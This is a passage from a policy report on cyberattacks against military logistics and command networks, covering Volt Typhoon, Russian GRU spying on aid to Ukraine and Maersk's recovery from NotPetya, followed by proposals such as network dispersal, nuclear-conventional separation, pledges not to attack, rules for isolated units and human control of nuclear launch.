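Reed also thinks AI can make supply lines harder to attack. According to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), he blames their vulnerability on just-in-time delivery systems, which leave no slack and follow patterns an enemy can study. He wants software to randomise routes and send supplies before units ask for them, which would make a stolen timetable less useful. But a staff that lost its software could follow a fixed timetable more easily than hundreds of random routes, so his proposal would also make logistics more dependent on data.

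### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the start of its intrusions into networks in Guam and the mainland United States to mid-2021. Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, has a naval base and a large air base that American forces would use in a war over Taiwan. In May 2023 Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

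American agencies went further in February 2024. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which the US cyber-defence agency published with the NSA, the FBI and others, confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam. The hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years, so the operation probably began well before 2021. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure. They had three main reasons:

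- The choice of victims did not fit ordinary spying. A water utility has few secrets that a foreign government would want.
- After stealing passwords, the hackers did very little. They explored the network and returned over several years to check that they could still get in, but they did not carry off the victims' data as spies would.
- Some of them could reach machinery. In one case they had entered one control system and were in a position to enter a second.

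Such access could let an attacker interfere with power and water supplies or the cooling of server rooms. Cooling matters to AI-supported command because data centres have to shut down if they overheat.

The agencies' reasoning is persuasive, but they inferred the purpose from the hackers' behaviour, and nobody has published a Chinese order to prepare for sabotage. Volt Typhoon is also not publicly known to have switched anything off. That may be because the war it was preparing for has not come, or because Beijing values the access mainly as a threat. Ferren, Segal and Doshi suggest the second explanation in *The Cyber Gap*, where they write that Chinese hacking provides leverage in peacetime as well as disruption in war.

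China publicly denies responsibility, and its foreign ministry called the 2023 warning disinformation. In 2024 a state computer-virus centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing to get bigger budgets. But The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had connected the intrusions with American support for Taiwan. The Americans present reportedly took this as an indirect admission and a warning. If that account is right, Beijing gained something from the discovery, because the intrusions could deter the United States only if it knew about them.

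In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon had used to hide its traffic. The group then relied more on short-lived chains of hijacked devices. It uses each chain for about four hours on average and can build a new one in less than two minutes, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). The researchers at Black Lotus Labs who found this had notified hundreds of victims by October 2026, including defence contractors and organisations in shipping, rail and aviation. Sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

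Breaking up the chains removes a route into the victims' networks, but the hackers keep any passwords they have stolen. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) covers an American action in August 2026 against a China-backed operation that had used hijacked devices to target power companies. The same limit probably applies to that action.

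### Russian spying on aid to Ukraine

Russian military intelligence (the GRU) has broken into transport companies to track supplies rather than stop them. In May 2025, CISA and other agencies from the United States and ten allied countries published *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies*. It describes a campaign by GRU unit 26165 against dozens of organisations in 13 countries that moved aid to Ukraine by air, sea and rail. The hackers looked for accounts that held train schedules and shipping manifests, which listed each shipment's sender, recipient, route, container number and contents.

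The unit also tried to access internet-connected cameras. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81 percent of the attempts were in Ukraine, 10 percent in Romania and 4 percent in Poland. The unit could use cameras near border crossings and railway stations to confirm that a shipment listed on a stolen manifest had arrived, much as Israel used the traffic cameras in Tehran.

The agencies called the campaign espionage, which fairly describes what the hackers did, but an officer who knows which train carries shells can pass that information to a missile crew or a saboteur. In November 2025 an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, which carries aid to Ukraine, and Poland blamed Russian intelligence. No public evidence connects the explosion with stolen schedules. The hackers had also studied a company that makes railway control equipment, which is of limited use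 to someone who only wants to know what is on the trains. The agencies could not confirm that the hackers got into the company's systems.

Good information about aid shipments may have helped keep the war inside Ukraine. Russia has not fired missiles at aid in Poland or Romania, and if it knows when a shipment will cross the border, it can wait and attack it in Ukraine. This is speculation, since fear of a war with NATO would also explain Russia's restraint.

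### How long a transport network takes to recover

The best-documented case of a transport company losing its computers is Maersk, the Danish firm that then carried about one in seven of the world's shipping containers. On 27 June 2017, a program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian tax-accounting software to about 7,000 companies, including Maersk. It seems to have been built only to destroy, though it looked like ransomware. Maersk was not the intended target, so the case gives a low estimate of what a deliberate attack could do.

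| Time after the attack | State of Maersk's business |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 days | Affected terminals could not move cargo |
| 4 days | The terminal in Los Angeles reopened |
| 6 days | Key applications worked again |
| 10 days | Staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs |
| 2 weeks | Business was back to normal, according to the chief executive |
| 5 weeks | Staff and contractors had rebuilt all the company's technology |

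*Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports that Maersk's ships sailed normally while staff ashore improvised with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. The key applications reopened on 3 July, according to *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017). Maersk's chairman said the company rebuilt its IT infrastructure in ten days (ITPro, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*), while a contractor said the recovery took five weeks (Deloitte, *Delivering sustainable transformation*). Both can be right if the chairman meant the emergency reinstallation and the contractor meant everything that followed.

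Maersk's chairman said that volume fell by 20 percent during the ten days, according to Supply Chain Dive. That is two days' cargo, or about 2 percent of a quarter's. But CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller* carries a company statement that volumes fell by 2.5 percent in the third quarter while the world market grew by 5 percent. If Maersk would otherwise have grown with the market, it lost about 7 percent of its expected volume, about three times the loss from those ten days. Some of the gap may have had other causes, but customers who move their cargo elsewhere do not all return as soon as the computers are restored. The company expected no further effect in the fourth quarter, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*.

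Maersk was also lucky. Wired reported in 2018 that the program had wiped all but one copy of the records that control who can use the company's network. The remaining copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the program reached it.

Suppose an army has to ship 100 loads at a rate of ten a day. An attack stops the ports for two days, they work at 80 percent for the next eight, and then they recover. After ten days only 64 loads have left, and the last one leaves between three and four days late. That delay would matter little in a war that lasts a year, but in the first week of a Chinese landing on Taiwan it could decide whether American reinforcements arrive in time. A real attacker would also choose the worst moment, go after the backups and try again. On the other hand, a military can put its own cargo at the front of the queue, and staff can restore software from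 a good copy, which they could not do with the fuel tanks Iran bombed.

### Spying and sabotage look alike

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan explained why intrusions like these worry governments so much. Breaking into a well-defended network and learning how it works can take months or years, so a state that might want to disrupt a rival's railways in a war has to get in during peacetime. States also break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, for example to learn what attacks a rival is planning. A government that finds an intruder often cannot tell whether the purpose is sabotage or defense, because the same stolen password lets someone read a train schedule or delete it. It may assume the worst and break into the rival's networks in return, which gives the rival the same reason to worry.

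There is some evidence that the United States has done this too. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially crippling software in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning, though President Trump denied the story.

Volt Typhoon seems to be a problem for the theory, because the American agencies believe they could tell what the hackers intended. They reached a different conclusion about Salt Typhoon, another group of Chinese hackers.

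| Campaign | Networks entered | Behaviour inside | Agencies' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | American power, water, transport and communications | Kept access and took little besides passwords | Preparation for disruption |
| Salt Typhoon | Infrastructure on several continents | Kept long-term access to feed Chinese intelligence | Espionage |
| GRU unit 26165 | Firms carrying aid to Ukraine | Took manifests and watched cameras | Espionage |

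The verdict on Salt Typhoon comes from CISA (2025), which said the hackers' activity overlapped with that group's. In each case investigators could study what the hackers had done over a long period, whereas a railway that finds an intruder on the night before a war has a few hours to investigate. Even the settled verdicts are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Bamber and Shelley call Volt Typhoon an espionage campaign that analysts assessed as preparation for disruption. An allied advisory of April 2026 listed it among groups that use hijacked devices "to spy and steal data", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

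A correct judgment about an intruder's intent can also quickly become outdated. Hackers who have only ever copied manifests can start deleting them as soon as someone orders it, so knowing what they wanted last year gives little assurance about what they will do tomorrow. This weaker version of Buchanan's argument still holds.

### Delay without bloodshed, or an attack on the homeland

Chinese leaders could see sabotage of American logistics as a moderate alternative to firing on American bases. If cranes stopped in California and the power failed on Guam, American forces would arrive late, and perhaps nobody would die. Beijing might finish its operation before Washington had to decide whether to fight. The record described earlier, that cyber operations have seldom led to violence, would encourage this view, as would the blackout in Caracas, for which President Trump took credit.

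American leaders could see the same attack very differently. The power station that serves a base also serves hospitals, and it may take days to learn whether anyone has died. American policy in 2018 extended the nuclear threat to attacks on civilian infrastructure. The 2022 policy no longer spelled this out, and a nuclear reply to a blackout is very unlikely. Conventional escalation is the more likely danger, because it would be much harder to persuade Congress to spare bases on the Chinese mainland if a Chinese attack had left voters without running water.

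The NotPetya attack shows that a government may respond slowly when the matter is not urgent. The United States and Britain took more than seven months, until February 2018, to blame Russia, and the White House promised "international consequences", Meyer (2018) reports in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*. No military retaliation followed. But Russia was not trying to keep American troops from reaching a war, and the damage was mostly commercial. An attack launched as a Chinese invasion fleet sailed would leave little doubt about who was responsible or why.

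*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. The organisers of a later exercise said Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting open war, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*.

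Hidden access also creates an incentive to strike first, because the intruder can lose it at any moment. Suppose Washington responds to a crisis by ordering every port and utility to search its networks and change its passwords. The order would be defensive, but Chinese leaders would know that within a week they might lose an option they had spent years preparing. If they already thought war was likely, they would have a reason to use it before losing it. Removing intruders before a crisis is safer, though Volt Typhoon's persistence since 2024 suggests that this is hard to do completely.

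### When intrusions become cheap

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

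The British advice is sound but hard to apply in military supply chains. CISA found that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger ones or to important locations. Such firms used to have some protection because skilled hackers were scarce and had higher priorities. In 2024, Lorna Mahlock, the head of the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, already expected Volt Typhoon to inspire copycats (Demarest, 2024, *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says*), and AI makes copying easier.

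When intrusions take little effort, the intruder's intentions are also harder to infer. The agencies' judgment about Volt Typhoon depended partly on how much effort the intruders had made. A state that puts skilled people to work for years on a water utility with nothing to steal must have some other purpose. If software can break into a thousand utilities in a week, finding an intruder in one of them is much weaker evidence of what the intruder's government is planning.

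A criminal could also set off a crisis by accident. If a gang using a rented AI model shut down a port on the Pacific coast while Chinese ships were gathering near Taiwan, American officials would have good reason to suspect Beijing, just as they wrongly suspected Iraq in 1998. Such a coincidence becomes more likely as more gangs get better tools.

AI could in principle ease one part of Buchanan's dilemma. If AI let a state get into an enemy's railway networks within days of a war starting, the state would have less need to break in during peacetime. But the attacks the British agency described used known methods against weak defences, so they do not show that anyone can do quickly what took Volt Typhoon years. If such fast intrusions become possible, a government will no longer be reassured by searching its networks and finding no intruders.

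## Proposals to make attacks on command networks less dangerous

No government can find every intruder or stop every missile, so most proposals assume that parts of a command network will fail in a war. Engineers can design the network to fail gradually. Governments can separate nuclear systems from conventional ones, promise not to attack certain targets, and decide in advance what a unit may do after losing contact. They can do much of this without a rival's agreement, but each measure requires money, slows operations or limits their freedom to attack.

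### Networks that degrade gracefully

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider describes two ways governments can protect the hubs that process information and issue orders. They can build several overlapping hubs, which she considers the safest and most expensive choice. Or they can harden the few they have, which costs less but relies on defenders keeping attackers out, and nobody can prove beforehand that they will. She also recommends manual methods for when the software fails. Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three designs for small staffs that use AI and found the one they call "adaptive" the most resilient. They still want people on the staff who can check the software's advice and take over if the network fails.

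Suppose a military does all its data processing in one centre, and an attack has an even chance of destroying it. The military could instead build five smaller centres, each able to do a quarter of the work. If the enemy attacks all five and has an even chance of destroying each, the results are as follows.

| Layout | Keeps full capacity | Keeps at least half | Loses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
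| One centre | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Five smaller centres | 19% | 81% | 3% |

A dispersed network is less likely to survive intact but almost never fails completely, which weakens the incentive to strike first. Spare links also help leaders send orders to hold fire.

Keeping five copies of the data in agreement slows the system down, and manual skills fade without practice. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on GPS. Keeping a targeting staff that can work without AI is harder than reviving a course, because few armies will pay hundreds of analysts to stand by in case a server fails. A smaller reserve staff that could handle only the most important targets is more realistic.

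Iran's mosaic defence, which critics can also cite as a warning that dispersal loosens control, dispersed authority rather than equipment. A standing permission to fire replaces orders from above. Spare radio links keep those orders coming, so a military that spends more on links should need fewer such permissions. Dispersing equipment could still loosen control if every link fails, because local officers with their own data centre would be better able to fight on alone.

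China and the United States both want more backups in their networks, although the Pentagon is also putting more of its forces on a single platform, Maven.

### Separating nuclear from conventional command

Giving nuclear forces their own command network would let an enemy attack conventional forces without touching nuclear ones. This is the obvious remedy for the inadvertent escalation that Posen, Talmadge and Acton described. In Schneider's analysis, a separate network with many routes is also the most resilient kind. The state would need dedicated satellites, transmitters and headquarters for its nuclear forces, and would have to tell its rivals which ones they were.

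The United States is moving some of its nuclear and conventional communications onto separate satellites. Its AEHF satellites carry jam-resistant messages for both, and the Space Force plans separate successors for the two missions. In July 2025 it chose Boeing to build the nuclear ones. In other areas the trend is towards integration. In October 2024 the commander of American nuclear forces saw AI as a chance for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). His successor said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission.

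Full separation would be very hard because, as Shanahan warns, so many conventional sensors and networks feed the nuclear system. New satellites would separate the messages but not the data they are based on. Cost is another obstacle. The United States is already projected to spend $154 billion on nuclear command, communications and warning between 2025 and 2034. Schneider notes that governments struggle to justify costly equipment that has only a nuclear mission, so they give it conventional missions too.

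Even complete separation could backfire by showing an attacker what to hit. A country with two nuclear command posts would have identified both for an enemy planning a disarming strike. Supporters of separation can reply that such an enemy would spend years looking for those posts anyway, while an enemy fighting a limited war would use that information to avoid them. The reply is convincing for the United States and Russia, whose submarines and missiles would probably survive the loss of several command posts. It is less convincing for North Korea or Pakistan, which have smaller forces and more to fear from a disarming strike.

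Separating nuclear from conventional command networks also works only if an attacker believes the separation is real. Encrypted orders to a tank brigade look much like encrypted orders to a missile submarine, so an attacker cannot confirm that a "nuclear-only" satellite carries no conventional traffic. China may also prefer to keep the ambiguity, and neither China nor the United States has declared a policy of general separation.

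### Pledges not to attack, and approval rules

Cleobury and Mennesson (2025), in *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, propose that the major powers promise not to target satellites used for nuclear command. They describe the promise as a way to build confidence that requires little of those powers and could bridge competing visions of security in space. In their paper for RSIS (2025), a Singapore institute, they note that the satellites are few and belong mostly to the United States, Russia and China. CSIS proposes norms or treaties on attacks against the "decision and processing layers" of a nuclear rival's network, which would protect much more than satellites because these layers include data centres that support AI.

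No agreement forbids attacks on nuclear command functions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, and the existing legal protection shrank when New START expired in February 2026. That treaty, the last to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means that the other used to check compliance. A 1971 agreement with no end date requires the United States and Russia to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. China joined neither agreement.

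A pledge about targets is almost impossible to verify. In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim nuclear missiles at each other's countries, but neither side could check that the other had complied, and crews could have re-aimed the missiles in minutes. Pledges about cyber operations are even harder to verify, because spying and preparation for sabotage look so alike. Some rules about movement in space can be verified. In 2021 Acton and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment proposed keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites, which governments could monitor with telescopes and radar. Such zones would not protect the satellites from jamming, hacking or a missile fired from the ground.

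Sparing a shared hub could put an attacker at a serious military disadvantage, because the enemy's conventional units would still be able to communicate. A pledge to spare such hubs could therefore reward a country for routing conventional orders through its nuclear network. The best answer is to protect only systems that carry no conventional combat traffic, which would give governments a reason to separate their networks. But outsiders cannot read encrypted traffic, so they would again have trouble telling which systems qualify.

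If most attackers kept a pledge not to attack warning radars, there would be fewer such attacks, but each would be more frightening. The rarer these attacks are in conventional wars, the more each one looks like the start of a nuclear strike. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile, provided that leaders who lose a radar can quickly ask the other side what it is doing.

Without needing a treaty, a government could require a senior political leader to approve any strike that might blind a nuclear-armed enemy. The leader would first hear advice on what else the target is used for. Most of these targets are fixed sites, such as radars, transmitters and data centres, so leaders could review them before a war. This would reduce the delay that critics usually object to.

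A more serious problem is that approval can become a formality. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for air strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all. The rule may still have discouraged commanders from proposing worse strikes. An approval rule for blinding strikes would also depend on good intelligence, because officials can't weigh a hub's nuclear role if they believe the hub serves only conventional forces.

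China and the United States have made no joint pledge of this kind. In *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), experts from both countries tried to prepare for one by gathering unclassified knowledge that the two sides could discuss. Jiang (2026) writes that the unofficial dialogue called for attention to cyber threats and nuclear entanglement, but that official policy never reflected its points. He adds that the two countries have very little trust in each other on cybersecurity, and that satellite internet services such as Starlink have made space security and cybersecurity harder to separate. A pledge limited to satellites in orbit could fail to cover an attack on their ground stations.

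China prefers a broader promise. It has long proposed that the five officially recognised nuclear powers agree not to use nuclear weapons first, and a recent white paper repeats the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association. American leaders would worry less about losing a warning radar if they fully trusted such a promise, but they would have most reason to doubt it during a war. The association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that President Trump said he got "a very positive response" when he discussed denuclearisation with Xi Jinping in May 2026, but that China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.

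### Orders for units and weapons out of contact

Some militaries have long had rules for what their forces should do if they lose contact with command. Under the "fail-safe" procedure of the late 1950s, American nuclear bombers flew to a set point after an alarm, then turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. Britain takes the opposite approach with its missile submarines, which could act after losing contact. Each prime minister writes their commanders sealed letters of instruction, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government.

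The same choice applies to conventional units. Their orders can limit what they may attack, where, and for how long. Time limits involve a trade-off. Suppose an attack cuts a missile unit's communications, and 72 hours later leaders agree to a ceasefire that the unit does not hear about.

| Permission to fire expires after | Hours of silence while the war continues | Hours of possible fire after the ceasefire |
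|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 60 | 0 |
| 48 hours | 24 | 0 |
| 120 hours | 0 | 48 |
| No limit | 0 | Until contact returns |

A short time limit protects the ceasefire but lets an enemy stop the unit from fighting by jamming its radio. Commanders could keep the limit secret, but then the other side would not know that isolated units will stop. A limit on targets has a smaller military drawback. Iranian drones hit the Omani port of Duqm on the second day of the war, so even a 48-hour limit would not have prevented the attack. A standing order not to attack neutral countries might have prevented it, if the crew really was acting on general instructions. Combining the time and target limits would let a unit defend itself and finish approved military tasks, but require a new order for anything else.

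The Pentagon set a similar rule in 2012 for weapons that can guide themselves. Under its directive on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that loses contact may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already chosen. A system that cannot finish its attack within the time its commander intended must stop or ask for further instructions. A 2023 revision added geographic limits.

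Armies under heavy jamming have a strong reason to resist such rules, since a drone that abandons its attack when it loses its signal is easy to defeat. But most onboard guidance in Ukraine only completes an attack on a target an operator has marked, which the American rule allows. The rule would mainly restrict the more dangerous drones that search for targets on their own.

China has said it would accept a ban on autonomous weapons that meet several criteria, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. This definition is so narrow that the ban would not cover most real weapons, including a drone with a timer that ends its mission.

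International talks have produced no binding limits. At a UN conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating rules for weapons that can kill without human control. Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The conference works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records wide support there, but these resolutions do not bind governments.

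### Human control of nuclear weapons

Officials come closest to agreeing on human control of nuclear launch decisions. The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 supports it but is not binding. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States made a broader promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, wording that also covers the information leaders receive. Shanahan notes that a draft of the American declaration on military AI contained similar language, but that the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

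The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish doctrines ruling out systems that decide on nuclear use by themselves. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. China did not vote against it, which implies that it abstained.

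| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
| Conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, December 2026 | Absent | Absent |

About a third of the countries at the February summit backed its declaration (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). At the December conference, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, 75 countries called on those states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

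Britain and France voted against a resolution close to their own stated policy. Likely reasons are that it ties human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons and that nuclear powers dislike the Assembly making demands about their command systems. Their votes are therefore weak evidence that they want machines to decide on nuclear use.

A promise of human control is also incomplete, because it mainly addresses a launch by a machine. Pre-delegating launch authority to a human officer would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement even if the officer had lost all contact with the capital and was relying on false data. The promise would do more to prevent inadvertent escalation if governments also followed Shanahan's advice to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options. Rivals could not verify compliance, but a president who knew which parts of a briefing came from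 software could at least ask for a second source.

### Links between leaders

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It ran by cable through northern Europe, with a radio backup, and a Finnish farmer once cut the cable with a plough. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links. A hotline built today would have to survive deliberate attack. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, has worked on one called CATALINK, which would send short, authenticated text messages between leaders over several independent networks. Text is slower than a phone call, but it needs little bandwidth and is less prone to translation errors.

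A more common problem between the United States and China is that calls go unanswered. China did not respond to urgent American calls after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have sometimes argued that hotlines encourage American forces to take risks, much as seat belts might encourage speeding. This argument makes some sense for patrols near China's coast, but little once the two sides are firing missiles and both governments need to explain what they are attacking.

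The United States and China made modest progress in 2026. After the May summit, China said Presidents Trump and Xi would keep in touch through meetings, calls and letters and would expand military dialogue, according to the Free Press Journal's *Trump Xi summit focused on strategic stability despite limited major breakthroughs*. China also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI, but gave no date, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no matching American statement at the time. Neither commitment requires a communication link that would work after an attack on satellites and cables.

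A surviving hotline is of limited use if the leader at the other end cannot pass the agreement on to their forces. An attacker who wants a war to end would have to spare, or help restore, some channel from the enemy's capital to its forces. In August 1945 Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender by radio, then sent members of his family to overseas commands to make sure they obeyed. Most of the commands did, but this required a working transmitter and a living leader whose orders the army would accept.
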